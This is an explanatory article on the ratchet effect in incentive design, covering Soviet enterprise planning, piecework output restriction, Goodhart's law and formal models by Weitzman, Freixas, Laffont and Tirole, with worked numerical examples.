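# The ratchet effect: what happens when performance targets are set from past performance

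## What planning from the achieved level means

The ratchet effect is a loss of performance that occurs when people expect a good result today to bring a harder target tomorrow. Western scholars of the Soviet economy described it in the 1950s, and economists have since studied the same problem in piecework, sales quotas and the regulation of private firms.

Suppose a steelworks with an annual plan of 1,000 tonnes produces 1,100, and its manager earns a bonus for beating the plan by 10%. The planners conclude that the works can make 1,100 tonnes and set next year's plan at that figure. The output that earned an extra reward this year will then only meet the plan, and beating it by 10% again would take 1,210 tonnes. If 1,100 is the most the furnaces can yield, a single breakdown or late delivery of ore will cost the manager the bonus. If he had foreseen this, he might have stopped at 1,020.

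The target is the figure against which the planners judge the result. The planners are the principal, who sets the target and gives the reward. The manager is the agent, whose performance the principal judges. In other settings, the agent may be a worker, a whole firm or an AI system. Planning from the achieved level means setting the next target by adding to, or averaging, the agent's past results.

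Ratcheting is the principal's practice of revising targets in light of past performance. The ratchet effect is the agent's response, which is to hold back or manipulate results so that later targets stay low. Aranda, Arellano and Davila (2013) make this distinction in a footnote to *Ratcheting Effect and the Role of Relative Target Setting*. It is worth keeping because many writers use one name for both. The economist Susan Linz, for instance, uses "ratchet effect" for the planners' practice in her encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect*.

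A principal can ratchet targets without causing managers to reduce their effort. If the steelworks has installed a better furnace, a higher plan reflects a lasting change, and a manager who is due to retire in December has no reason to fear next year's plan. Aranda and colleagues studied 376 branches of a travel retailer between 2002 and 2006 and found that branches which had beaten their revenue target tended to get a higher one the next year. This is good evidence of ratcheting, but it does not alone establish that branch managers were holding back. Bain, Miller and colleagues (1987), in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, modelled a manager who receives a fixed bonus for reaching the target and a further reward for exceeding it, and showed that such a manager understates capacity only under certain conditions. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024),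 in *The Ratchet Effect*, tested for the effect among senior managers and executives and rejected the hypothesis, because managers who had done well tended to find their next target easier.

### The Soviet firm

The phrase "from the achieved level" comes from Soviet planning. Igor Birman used it as the title of a 1978 article in *Soviet Studies*. He had run the planning departments of two Soviet factories before moving to the United States, and he wrote the article from that experience, without citing the Soviet literature.

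Planners relied heavily on last year's figure partly because the job of planning was so large. The CIA's *Comparing Planned and Actual Growth of Industrial Output in Centrally Planned Economies* (1980) describes how an annual plan was drawn up. Party leaders issued general guidelines. Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, turned them into output figures for commodities that made up about 80% of industrial production by value, and divided these among ministries and republics, which passed them down to enterprises. A long negotiation followed over what each enterprise would produce and which inputs it would get. Gosplan then compared planned supply with planned demand for each commodity. Every correction upset other balances, and the CIA's analysts thought that Gosplan probably followed up only the first round of consequences. With this much to reconcile, Gosplan could hardly inspect each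 enterprise and estimate what it was able to produce. But it did have last year's output, which showed that the enterprise could produce at least that much. According to Linz, planners estimated an enterprise's capacity directly from its past performance and added an allowance for rising productivity.

Planners did ask managers about capacity during the negotiations, but the answers were unreliable because they affected the plan. Harrison (2005), in *The Fundamental Problem of Command*, describes this as a general weakness of the Soviet hierarchy: superiors could not handle all the detail themselves, so they relied on subordinates to select and summarise it, and the subordinates had their own reasons to omit or distort things. Economists would now say that managers held private information about capacity and that planners could not commit to ignoring whatever they learned.

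The American economist Joseph Berliner based the classic account of the manager's side on the testimony of émigrés who had worked in the Soviet economy. In his 1952 account, as Grigoriadis summarises it in lecture slides, managers knew that anything they revealed about their production potential would affect their later plans. According to its contents list, Berliner's 1957 book on the Soviet factory manager has two chapters on what he called the "safety factor", a margin that the manager kept in reserve. One chapter covers the production plan and the other covers the procurement of inputs.

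The bonus system made such a margin valuable. Harrison's *Forging Success* (2010), citing Berliner's book, reports that a director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short lost a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200%. Linz puts the usual bonus at 40 to 60% of monthly salary. Production above the plan raised the bonus further, but Grigoriadis calls the increase mild. A manager therefore stood to lose much more by narrowly missing the target than he could gain by exceeding it, so a hidden reserve that would secure next year's bonus was worth more to him than a record result now.

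Linz lists several ways managers built and kept reserves. They ordered more inputs than they needed while the plan was being negotiated, and they continually pressed for investment. New capacity did not count as part of the enterprise until a state committee had certified it, and by then the manager usually had another project under way. When an enterprise could have far exceeded its plan, the manager might save the materials for a later period or trade them unofficially with other firms. He might also produce the extra goods without reporting them, and then keep them in reserve or sell them unofficially. The ratchet put more pressure on managers because a higher target did not bring a matching increase in materials.

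The claim that managers held back a great deal because of the ratchet rests largely on what former insiders said. Harrison, writing about evidence on false reporting from similar informants, points out that the authorities let only low-level personnel emigrate, that many of them knew of events at second hand, and that censors had vetted the Soviet press reports that scholars read alongside the interviews. Scholars also disputed whether planners ratcheted at all. In 1980 David Granick argued from Soviet statistics that planners did not raise targets in response to higher performance. Keren (1982), in *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning*, replied with East German data in which planners adjusted targets after the event, partly in response to performance, and he read Granick's own Soviet sources as proof that the ratchet existed. Keren's reply supports the accepted view of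 what planners did, but it is weaker support for the claim about how managers responded.

Some Soviet economists recognised the problem. Liberman (1962), in *Improve Economic Management and Planning*, complained that over-detailed planning and bargaining over plans were strangling industry. He wanted managers to draft most of the plan themselves because he thought this would reveal the real reserves.

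### American pieceworkers

The mechanism depends little on state ownership. Many American factories of the early twentieth century paid piece rates, a fixed sum for each item a worker made. When workers on a job began to earn well, the employer could time the job again and cut the rate. Workers then had to make more pieces for the same day's pay, much as a Soviet manager had to produce more to meet a raised plan.

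Stanley Mathewson documented the response in *Restriction of Output among Unorganized Workers* (1931). One of his main points was that workers limited their output without any union telling them to. Donald Roy, a sociologist who took a job as a machine operator, described two kinds of behavior in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952). On jobs with generous rates, his fellow operators stopped at an understood level of earnings because they believed that earning more would bring a rate cut. Roy called this quota restriction, and it is the ratchet effect in the strict sense. On badly paid jobs, where even hard work would not lift piece earnings above the guaranteed hourly wage, they took the guarantee and worked slowly, which he called goldbricking. An observer who saw only low output could easily confuse the two, but goldbricking need not involve fear of a future rate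 cut, because extra effort would not raise the worker's pay even at the current rate.

Under piecework, unlike in the case of a single factory manager, the employer sets one rate for everyone who does a job. One fast worker can therefore bring a rate cut on all the others, which gives the group a reason to police its members. According to *Managers and the ratchet effect*, an undated teaching note, workers implicitly agree on a proper standard, tell newcomers about it, and punish those who exceed it with ostracism and occasionally violence. Even a worker who doesn't care about next year's rate therefore has good reason to slow down.

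Bhaskar (2013), in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, lists Mathewson and Roy among the workplace studies that document restriction of output, and adds a case in which a firm installs new machinery and neither the firm nor the workers know how much a person can reasonably produce with it. Using the first results to correct the standard is efficient, but workers who expect the correction have less incentive to work hard while the firm is still learning. Time-and-motion studies help less where workers get faster with experience. Sales quotas raise the same difficulty, since firms usually adjust them to past sales. Brahm and Poblete (2018), in *Incentives and Ratcheting in a Multiproduct Firm*, modeled a sales force with goals based on past performance and ran a field experiment with 53 salespeople in Chile.

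### The relation to Goodhart's law

The ratchet effect is related to a better-known idea, Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern supplied the popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four different failures that this wording covers: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

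Regressional failure occurs because a measure reflects the thing of interest plus some error, so selecting the highest scores also selects some luck. A planner makes this mistake by treating a steelworks' best year as proof of its normal capacity. Extremal failure occurs when a relation that holds over the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Tonnes per furnace may be a fair sign of good management until somebody runs the furnaces so hard that the linings crack. In causal failure, the principal acts on a figure that accompanies the goal but does not cause it. Ordering a steelworks to burn more coal, for example, will not make it productive, even though productive steelworks burn a lot of coal. Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims, who knows how the principal uses the measure and manipulates it for that reason, as when a manager reports unfinished castings as finished.

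The ratchet effect is one of the adversarial failures, since the manager cuts production because of how the planners will use the production figure. It is unusual among them because gaming a measure usually pushes it up, so that it overstates the truth, whereas the manager who stops at 1,020 tonnes pushes it down, and the figure may be perfectly accurate. The measure is also a suitable one, since steel is what the planners wanted. The harm comes from using the figure to set next year's target.

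Last year's output was a reasonable guide to a steelworks' capacity until planners used it to set targets. After that, it reflected what the manager was willing to let them see, so the relation between output and capacity broke down in the way Goodhart's law describes. Measuring output more carefully will catch a manager who hides finished goods, but not one who chooses to make less steel than he could.

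### Automated targets and notation

In most companies a person sets the targets. Aranda and colleagues observe that firms seldom follow an agreed formula and rely mainly on subjective assessment, which lets a supervisor overlook a lucky year or be lenient with a branch after a bad one. With an automated target, a fixed formula or a program computes the target from recorded performance, without case-by-case judgement. For example, a sales quota might equal the average of the last four quarters. An agent who knows the formula can work out exactly how the current result will change the next target, whereas the Soviet manager had to guess.

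A few symbols make the comparison of such rules easier. Let yₜ stand for output in period t and Tₜ for the target in that period. The bonus rate b is what the agent earns for each unit above the target, so that the bonus is b(yₜ − Tₜ). A simple rule for the next target is

Tₜ₊₁ = Tₜ + λ(yₜ − Tₜ)

where λ, the adjustment rate, is the share of the gap between result and target that the principal carries into the next target. The opening example has λ = 1: the works beat its plan by 100 tonnes and the whole 100 went into the new plan. With λ = 0.5 the next plan would have been 1,050 tonnes, and had the works kept producing 1,100, the plans after that would have been 1,075 and 1,087.5, closing half of the remaining gap each year. With λ = 0 the plan stays at 1,000 whatever the works produces. A low λ thus leaves the agent several periods in which to profit from a lasting improvement before the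 target catches up.

Real rules are often more complicated. Soviet planners also added an allowance for productivity growth, and a principal may adjust targets at different rates after good and bad results. Although a mechanical ratchet turns in only one direction, targets can fall as well as rise, and Aranda and colleagues count both as ratcheting. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) built a feedback rule for targets into a model of an enterprise that plans over many periods.

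The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to a reward one period later. If γ is 0.9, a bonus of 1,000 roubles due next year counts for 900 today, and one due the year after counts for 810. A patient agent has a γ near 1. The manager who retires in December effectively has a γ of zero, so he will run the furnaces at full capacity however high λ is.

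## How a target that follows output weakens the reward for output

A manager who expects to stay in his job has to weigh the bonus an extra tonne earns this year against the bonuses he will lose later, when the plan is higher. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), the economist Martin Weitzman separated this problem from an earlier one. Before the planners fix a target, the manager has reason to understate what his enterprise can do. Once he has the target, he may hold back output so that the next one will be lower. Weitzman thought the first problem was probably more important, and he left the second out of his analysis because it was "very messy". He later returned to it and worked out how much of this year's bonus is left after subtracting the future losses.

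Four years later, Weitzman showed that the second problem has a simple solution if the target follows a simple enough rule. In his 1980 model, the agent earns a bonus of b(yₜ − Tₜ) each period, and the next target rises or falls by a share λ of that gap, as in the rule given earlier. The bonus can be negative, so the agent loses as much for each unit below the target as he gains for each unit above it.

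The target in this model affects how much the agent is paid, but he doesn't have to reach it to get paid. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, note that any scheme that pays a fixed amount plus b per unit of output can also be written as b times the output above a target. Raising the target by one unit therefore has the same effect on the agent as cutting his fixed pay by b. Because a higher target harms him only by reducing his pay, the harm is easy to add up.

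### What one extra tonne earns

Suppose the bonus rate is 10 roubles a tonne, λ is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The manager makes one extra tonne this year and then goes back to his usual output. His bonus this year rises by 10 roubles. Next year's target is half a tonne higher than it would have been, which costs him 5 roubles, or 4.50 in today's terms. Because his output is back to normal, the excess in the target then halves each year. Two years after the extra tonne, the target is a quarter of a tonne too high, which costs him 2.50 roubles, or about 2.03 in today's terms. The following year's loss is worth about 0.91. The losses over all future years add up to 8.18 roubles in today's terms, so the extra tonne earns him a net 1.82.

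The general case works in the same way. An extra unit raises the next target by λ. Each revision carries over a share 1 − λ of the old target, so the target after that is higher by λ(1 − λ), the following one by λ(1 − λ)², and so on. The discounted cost to the agent is

b[γλ + γ²λ(1 − λ) + γ³λ(1 − λ)² + …]

Each term in the brackets equals the one before it multiplied by γ(1 − λ), so the series adds up to γλ/(1 − γ + γλ). Subtracting this cost from the bonus gives the effective incentive, which is what one more unit of output is worth to the agent once he has allowed for the higher targets:

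b − bγλ/(1 − γ + γλ) = b(1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γλ)

With the numbers above, the fraction is 0.1/0.55, or 18%. Economists often prefer to write the result with an interest rate r in place of the discount factor. Since γ = 1/(1 + r), multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by 1 + r turns the effective incentive into

b · r/(r + λ)

Without discounting, the increases in the target (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) add up to one tonne, so the manager eventually gives back the whole bonus. The bonus is in effect an interest-free loan of 10 roubles, and his only gain is the use of the money until he has repaid it. The loan is more valuable when λ is low, because he repays it more slowly, and when the interest rate is high, because having the money early then matters more.

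A manager who finds a better way of making steel, and so raises output for good rather than for a single year, again keeps only 18% of the reward. If he makes one more tonne every year, he beats his target by a full tonne in the first year, half a tonne in the second and a quarter in the third, as the target catches up. His extra bonuses of 10, 5, 2.50 roubles and so on are worth 18.2 roubles today. Against a fixed target, he would collect an extra 10 roubles every year, worth 100 roubles today.

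### From a weaker incentive to lower output

The agent's output also depends on what effort costs him. Suppose producing y costs him y²/2, so the marginal cost at output y is y. He produces until the next unit costs him as much as it earns him. With b = 10 and a fixed target, he stops at 10. When the target follows his output with λ = 0.5, he stops at 1.8 if γ is 0.9, and at 0.2 if γ is 0.99.

The agent in Weitzman's model chooses the same output in every period, whatever the target. Because the rule is linear, a high or low first target lowers or raises his total earnings by a fixed sum, but doesn't change what one more unit of output is worth to him. An allowance for productivity growth that planners add to every target regardless of results doesn't affect his effort either. The model also allows for chance events, such as a breakdown or a lucky year. These change his bonus and later targets,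 but give him no reason to change his effort if he cares only about his average earnings.

In the long run the target also settles at 1.8, so the agent meets his plan exactly every year and earns no bonus. Someone reading the records would see a reliable enterprise with a realistic plan and no sign that it could produce 10. The agent's fixed pay must also be enough to make up for his effort, or he would do better to leave.

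The fall from 10 to 1.8 is so steep partly because of the assumed cost of effort. If the cost were y⁴/4, marginal cost would rise much faster, and the same loss of incentive would reduce output from 2.15 to 1.22, a fall of 43% rather than 82%. A factory close to its physical limits would therefore lose less output than one with a lot of slack. The formula gives the loss of incentive, but calculating the loss of output also requires knowing how costs rise.

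A principal who knew both λ and γ could in theory restore the original reward for output by raising the bonus rate from 10 to 55 roubles per tonne, because 18% of 55 is about 10. Once the target had caught up with output, the higher rate would cost the principal no more on average. But the manager would then lose 55 roubles instead of 10 for each tonne lost to a breakdown, and few people would want to take that risk.

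### Patience and the frequency of revision

The share of the bonus rate that survives depends only on the adjustment rate and the discount factor:

| Adjustment rate | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 91% | 53% | 9% |
| λ = 0.5 | 67% | 18% | 2% |
| λ = 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |

Patience makes the effect worse. Employers usually benefit when their staff think ahead, because a patient worker learns skills that take time to become useful and looks after his reputation. But when the target follows output, a patient worker also gives more weight to the higher targets that a good result today will bring. An agent with a γ of 0.5 keeps half his incentive even if the principal carries the whole gap into the next target, whereas one with a γ of 0.99 loses nine tenths of it when the principal carries over only 10%.

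Frequent revision has the same effect as patience, because a reward one period away loses little value when the periods are short. If the yearly interest rate is 10% and the principal closes half the gap between target and result once a year, about 17% of the incentive survives. If the principal closes half the gap every month, the monthly interest rate is about 0.8% and less than 2% of the incentive survives. A firm that updates its quotas more often to keep them accurate may therefore reduce the reward for selling more, even if the size of each correction stays the same.

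The table also shows that even a little ratcheting greatly weakens the incentive. At γ = 0.9, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 removes 47% of the incentive, while raising it from 0.1 to 1 removes only another 43%. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, found a similar pattern among salespeople at a Chilean drinks company. By their estimate, going from no ratcheting to some ratcheting reduced sales by twice as much as going from an average level to a high one.

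The agreement is weaker than it appears, because the model that Bojilov and colleagues set out, which they describe as following Weitzman's, predicts a straight line. In their version, the goal depends directly on last period's sales. An extra sale raises the next goal by λ and then has no further effect, so the surviving share is 1 − γλ, or 55% at λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. In the rule used above, each target starts from the previous one, so an increase carries over into later targets and only 18% survives. Two firms could therefore both report that they carry half of a good result into the next target but give their staff very different incentives.

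If a seller's quota is the average of sales in the last four quarters, one extra sale raises it by a quarter of a unit in each of the next four. With a quarterly discount factor γ of 0.9, the seller keeps 23% of the incentive, and with 0.99 about 2.5%. Whenever the weights on past results add up to one, the seller eventually gives back the full bonus from the extra sale, and the weights affect only how soon. A longer average helps the seller by postponing the repayment.

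### When the end is in sight

A manager who knows when he will leave can escape part of the repayment. Suppose that he doesn't discount at all (γ = 1) and that k periods remain after the present one. An extra unit now raises the remaining k targets by a total of

λ + λ(1 − λ) + … + λ(1 − λ)ᵏ⁻¹ = 1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ

The share of the reward he keeps is therefore (1 − λ)ᵏ. In the last period k is zero, so he keeps the full reward. One period earlier he keeps 1 − λ of it, and the share shrinks by the same factor with each earlier period.

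In a five-year job with λ = 0.5, a bonus rate of 10 and an effort cost of y²/2, the manager produces 0.6 in the first year, 1.25 in the second, then 2.5, 5 and 10. His total is a little over 19, compared with 50 under a fixed target. If he can choose when to finish a piece of work, he has the same reason to save it for the last year. With λ = 1, he produces nothing for four years and 10 in the fifth.

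Because output doubles every year in this record, a superior might think the manager was learning, when he could have produced 10 from the start. One way to distinguish learning from holding back output is to compare managers with equal experience but different leaving dates, since experience alone would not make output jump as a manager's leaving date approaches.

Discounting confines the effect to the last few periods. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the surviving shares over the same five years are 22%, 26%, 35%, 55% and 100%. Four years before the end, the manager's incentive is close to the 18% that a manager who never leaves would have.

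### Rules that reward holding back even when effort is free

In all these cases the agent produces less because effort is a burden and the reward for it has become small. If effort were no burden, he would produce as much as he could, since the reward for output, b(1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γλ), is above zero for every γ below 1. The linear rule weakens the incentive but never reverses it. This depends on the rule's symmetry: the agent loses money for a shortfall at the same rate as he earns it for an excess, and targets fall as readily as they rise. Without that symmetry, an agent may gain by producing less even when producing more would take no effort.

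Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 1 for each unit by which output exceeds last period's output, with no deduction for falling short. He can make up to 2 units without effort and starts from an output of zero. If he makes 2 in every period, he earns 2 once and then nothing, because he never again exceeds the previous result. If he alternates between 2 and 0, he earns 2 in every other period. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, alternating is worth 2/(1 − 0.81), or 10.5, more than five times as much as steady work, and the principal gets half as much output. Alternating is better for the agent whenever γ is above zero, so even an impatient agent would prefer it.

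A deduction for falling short of the target would remove the incentive to alternate between high and low output. The alternating agent would gain 2, lose 2, gain 2 and so on, which is worth about 1.05 at γ = 0.9, while steady production would still be worth 2. With the deduction, the scheme is Weitzman's linear rule with λ = 1.

Alternating works because a bad period lowers the target. A target that never falls prevents this, but it can reward the agent for improving slowly. Suppose the agent can make up to 5 units without effort and earns a reward of 1 each time he meets his target, which starts at 1 and is then always one more than his best result so far. If he makes 5 units immediately, he collects one reward and then faces a target of 6, which he can never meet. If he instead raises his output by one unit each period, from 1 to 5, he collects five rewards, worth about 4.1 at γ = 0.9.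 The principal then receives 15 units over those five periods instead of the 25 the agent could have made, and afterwards the agent has no reason to produce anything because he can't earn another reward.

A target that never falls can discourage output even when the bonus is symmetric. Suppose a factory normally makes 10 units and has a target of 10, but in one unusually good year it could make 11 with no extra effort. With λ = 0.5, making the extra unit earns the manager one unit of bonus now and raises the target to 10.5 for good. He then falls half a unit short in every later year, which at γ = 0.9 is equivalent to losing 4.5 units of bonus today, so he is better off not making the extra unit. Under the two-way rule, the target would have drifted back towards 10, and the good year would still have left him with a small gain. Researchers writing on a London School of Economics (LSE) blog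 describe a common belief that company targets rise after success and stay put after failure, but their own work on earnings targets led them to call this half true at best.

Bonuses that begin only at the target also discourage output when the target is clearly out of reach, because a few more tonnes earn the manager nothing and still raise the next plan. Weitzman warned in 1976 that very demanding targets might tempt enterprises to "fail badly". Hwang's *Target Ambiguity and Ratchet Effect* (2018) analyses a two-period model with this kind of bonus, in which both luck and effort affect the result. An extra unit of effort pays off now only if the result is above the target, and the higher target reduces the later bonus only if the manager would have beaten it. Suppose the chance of beating the target is 20% this year and 80% next year, and the principal carries half of the result into the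 next target. The extra unit then brings an expected gain of 0.2 and an expected loss of 0.4, so the manager is better off without it.

Hwang also derives the adjustment rate instead of assuming it. The principal starts with a guess about what is achievable and corrects it after seeing the first result. The result gets a lot of weight if the guess is uncertain and the measurement fairly precise, and half the weight if both are equally uncertain. So the agent has most reason to hold back when the principal knows least about the job. Hwang finds that the problem shrinks, however, if the principal can recognise how much of the result came from unusual effort.

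The fixed bonus in the Soviet contract that Bain and colleagues modelled is also a step of this kind, yet managers under it understate capacity only under certain conditions. Whether capacity is steady could matter. Suppose a factory can make exactly 10 units every year without effort, its first target is 8, and λ = 0.5. If the manager always makes 10, the targets run 8, 9, 9.5 and so on, never passing 10. He collects the fixed bonus every year and loses nothing by revealing his full capacity.

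Now suppose capacity is 8 in bad years and 12 in good ones, each equally likely. A manager who always produces at capacity faces targets that hover around 10, so he misses the fixed bonus in every bad year. If that bonus is 20 and each unit above the target earns 1, he earns an average of 11 a year. If he never makes more than 8, the target stays at 8 and he earns 20 every year. If the fixed bonus were only 1, he would do better by producing at capacity, earning an average of 1.5 a year instead of 1. In this example, the manager holds back when capacity varies and the fixed bonus is large compared with the reward for exceeding the target, roughly the situation Berliner's émigrés described.

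Bain and colleagues also showed that planners can use the ratchet to make managers reveal how fast average capacity is growing. Weitzman's linear rule gives some idea of how planners can detect growth. If an enterprise makes 2 units more each year and λ is 0.5, the target trails output by a constant 4 units. The manager of a growing enterprise earns a bonus every year, and planners who know λ can work out the growth rate from the gap.

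Output can also swing up and down without a ratchet. In *Performance Cycles*, Lagziel and Lehrer (2023) studied an agent whose pay rises with the sum of his last two outputs. A good past result helps him, so there is no ratchet, yet his effort still oscillates. After a strong period his pay is already high, and each further unit of output adds less to it than the one before, so he eases off. His record is then weak, so he works harder again. These swings shrink over time, whereas the agent in the alternating example keeps switching between 2 and 0 forever. When pay depends on a long record of past output in which older results gradually lose weight, the record moves steadily towards its final level. Lagziel and Lehrer mention fund management as a possible case, since investors judge managers by recent average returns.

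### A fixed rule that the agent knows

Weitzman's formula holds for an agent who knows λ and expects it to stay the same. In practice, he acts on what he believes about λ. If he wrongly thinks the target is fixed, he will produce 10 until he learns otherwise, and if he wrongly expects it to follow his output, he will hold back even though the target would not have risen. A firm that has never cut a piece rate can still suffer the ratchet effect because its workers remember cuts at their last employer.

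Uncertainty about the rule can also weaken the ratchet effect. Suppose an agent with a γ of 0.9 thinks the principal is equally likely to ignore past results (λ = 0) or carry them over in full (λ = 1). He would keep all of his incentive in the first case and 10% in the second, an average of 55%. If he knew that λ was 0.5, he would keep only 18%. The incentive falls fastest when λ first rises above zero, so a real chance of no ratcheting preserves much of it. A published ratcheting formula removes that chance, so an agent who faces one may hold back more than an agent who has to guess at a supervisor's habits, even if the targets move by the same amount on average.

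Freixas and colleagues object to a different assumption in Weitzman's model, that the planner commits in advance to a rule for revising the target and always follows it. They argue that planners usually make no such commitment. A planner who learned that a factory could make 10 would not feel bound to close half the gap each year, and one who saw an output of 1.8 might suspect that the manager was holding back. The formula describes how an agent responds to a rule, but it leaves out a principal who chooses each new target strategically after seeing the last result.

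## Why targets are raised even when everyone foresees the result

A planner who has made no promises uses last year's result to judge what the factory can do, then sets whatever target is best for the coming year. She may know that managers hold back because planners behave this way. But by the time she sees the result, the year's work is done, and leniency can't change how hard the manager worked. She therefore raises the target even though everyone could foresee the harm. Roland (1990) compared a planner who works out capacity rationally with one who corrects the plan mechanically, and allowed for managers who mistake one for the other. In a 1983 report, published as an article in 1985, Freixas and colleagues had already modelled the planner who makes no promises.

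### The price of revealing a low cost

Suppose a ministry buys one casting a year, for two years, from a workshop. An efficient workshop can make the casting for 2 roubles and an inefficient one for 5. Each workshop knows its own cost, but the ministry knows only that half of all workshops are inefficient. A casting is worth 10 roubles to the ministry. The ministry offers 5 roubles, because every workshop accepts that price and the ministry gains 5 each time. If it offered 2, it would gain 8 from an efficient workshop and nothing from an inefficient one, for an average of 4.

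An efficient workshop then earns 3 roubles a year above its cost. This is its information rent, the gain it makes because the ministry doesn't know how low its costs are.

Suppose the ministry asks efficient workshops to identify themselves in the first year. A workshop that does so can expect a price of 2 roubles in the second year, which leaves it no rent. If it hides its efficiency, it earns a rent of 3 roubles this year and another 3 next year. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, next year's rent is worth 2.70 today. To make honesty worthwhile, the ministry must therefore pay 2 roubles for the casting's cost, 3 for this year's rent and 2.70 for next year's, a total of 7.70.

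But if the ministry pays 7.70, an inefficient workshop will also claim to be efficient. It makes the casting at a cost of 5, takes the 7.70 and leaves before the ministry can ask it to work for 2. It gains 2.70, when telling the truth would have earned it nothing. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2025) call this the "take-the-money-and-run" strategy in *Turning the Ratchet*. Since every workshop would accept 7.70, the ministry would pay more without learning which workshops are efficient.

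The problem arises because the workshop is free to leave after the first year and the ministry is free to change what it pays. If an inefficient workshop that accepted 7.70 had to stay for the second year, it would lose 3 roubles that year, worth 2.70 today, and so would gain nothing by lying. If the ministry could promise to go on paying 5, an efficient workshop could safely be honest. Commitment is the principal's ability to bind itself in this way, so that it can't use what it learns when it sets later terms.

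So far the ministry has little reason to want the information, because paying 7.70 now and 2 next year costs as much in today's terms as paying 5 twice. Suppose, though, that it could use a second casting each year, worth 4 roubles. It would want to order this from an efficient workshop but not from an inefficient one. If it can commit to next year's terms, it can offer the same choice in both years: 5 roubles for one casting or slightly more than 7 for two. Efficient workshops take the larger order because they earn just over 3 roubles on it, compared with 3 on the smaller one. Inefficient workshops avoid it because they would lose almost 3. The ministry learns which workshops are efficient and doesn't use the knowledge against them. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) describe the same solution, in which a regulator who can commit offers the best one-year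 contract twice.

If the ministry cannot commit to future terms, a workshop that takes the larger order reveals that it is efficient, and next year the ministry will pay it only 4 roubles for two castings. It will therefore want 9.70 for the first order. An inefficient workshop would have to spend 10 to fill that order, so it declines, and the ministry can still tell them apart. With a third year, however, an efficient workshop would have 8.13 roubles of rent to protect and would want 12.13. An inefficient workshop could then fill the order at a gain of 2.13 and leave. The longer the relationship, the more the ministry must pay an efficient workshop to reveal itself. Ekmekci and colleagues cite a result by Gerardi and Maestri (2020) that in a relationship without an end, efficient agents never reveal themselves if both sides are very patient and inefficient agents are common enough.

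### Why different firms choose the same result

Pooling occurs when agents of different types behave alike, so the principal can't tell them apart. In the model of Freixas and colleagues, the planner pays a bonus for each unit of output, and an efficient firm can hide by producing only as much as an inefficient one would. Hiding costs it some of this year's bonus but protects next year's rent. All efficient firms hide if the rent is large enough, and all reveal themselves if the bonus is large enough. In between, only some hide. Each firm that reveals itself makes the rest look less efficient, so the planner offers them better terms, until hiding and revealing are equally attractive.

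A higher bonus makes hiding more expensive. In an example where costs rise with the square of output, doubling the bonus quadruples the cost of hiding. Suppose an efficient firm would produce twice as much as an inefficient one for the same bonus, and γ is 0.9. Under their formula, the planner must then set the bonus about 34% above what a unit is worth to it before every efficient firm will reveal itself. If the efficient firm would produce only 25% more, the bonus must be more than twice what a unit is worth. The planner gains too little from telling such similar firms apart to justify paying that much, so it lets them pool.

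The planner can also separate firms by making a first offer that is too low for the inefficient ones. In the example with one casting a year, the ministry could offer just over 4.70 roubles in the first year. Inefficient workshops would refuse, but efficient ones would accept because refusing would bring them only next year's rent, worth 2.70 today. In the second year, the ministry would pay the efficient workshops 2 and the others 5. This policy earns it an average of 8.50 roubles per workshop, compared with 9.50 if it pays everyone 5 in both years, because it goes without half the castings in the first year. But Freixas and colleagues show that when firms can vary their output, shutting out the inefficient ones can be the best policy, even if a planner with only one year to consider would keep both types.

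When there are only two types, the planner can sometimes separate them because there is a gap between them. Laffont and Tirole removed the gap by letting a firm's efficiency lie anywhere in a range. In their model, the firm carries out a public project in each of two periods. The regulator repays the cost and adds a payment that depends on how low the cost was, but can't tell whether a low cost comes from natural efficiency or hard work. Laffont and Tirole proved that no first-period contract can lead every type of firm to reveal its efficiency.

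The proof relies on very small lies. If a firm's efficiency can take any value in a range, there is always a slightly more or less efficient type that it can imitate. Suppose that a firm that overstates its cost by x roubles earns x² less this year but 0.9x more next year, because the regulator expects less of it. Overstating by 1 rouble loses the firm 1 rouble and gains it 0.90, so it isn't worthwhile, but overstating by 0.10 loses only 0.01 and gains 0.09. The regulator could deter small lies by paying more for each rouble saved. But then a firm would do better to work extra hard, pass for a slightly more efficient one, collect the higher payment and leave before the second year.

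Laffont and Tirole found that when the regulator is fairly sure how efficient the firms are, the best contract involves a great deal of pooling, meaning that firms of differing efficiency meet the same cost target. In the simplest version, every firm has the same target. Suppose it is 10. A firm that would spend 12 without any effort has to save 2, while a more efficient firm that would spend 11 has to save only 1. In the simple case they worked out, average effort was as high as with full commitment, but the least efficient firms worked too hard and the most efficient too little. A regulator who looked only at average effort would miss this loss. The loss in Weitzman's model is different, because everyone's output falls.

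Principals may be unable to commit to a plan that would avoid these losses. Freixas and colleagues point out that commitment could never leave a planner worse off, since the planner could always commit to doing what it would have done anyway. But a promise may not be credible, and a new planner may not feel obliged to keep a predecessor's promises. Laffont and Tirole add that today's government can't bind the next one, and that companies can't write contracts for tasks and technologies that don't exist yet. A long-term plan would also have to specify how the principal will respond to any new information about the firm.

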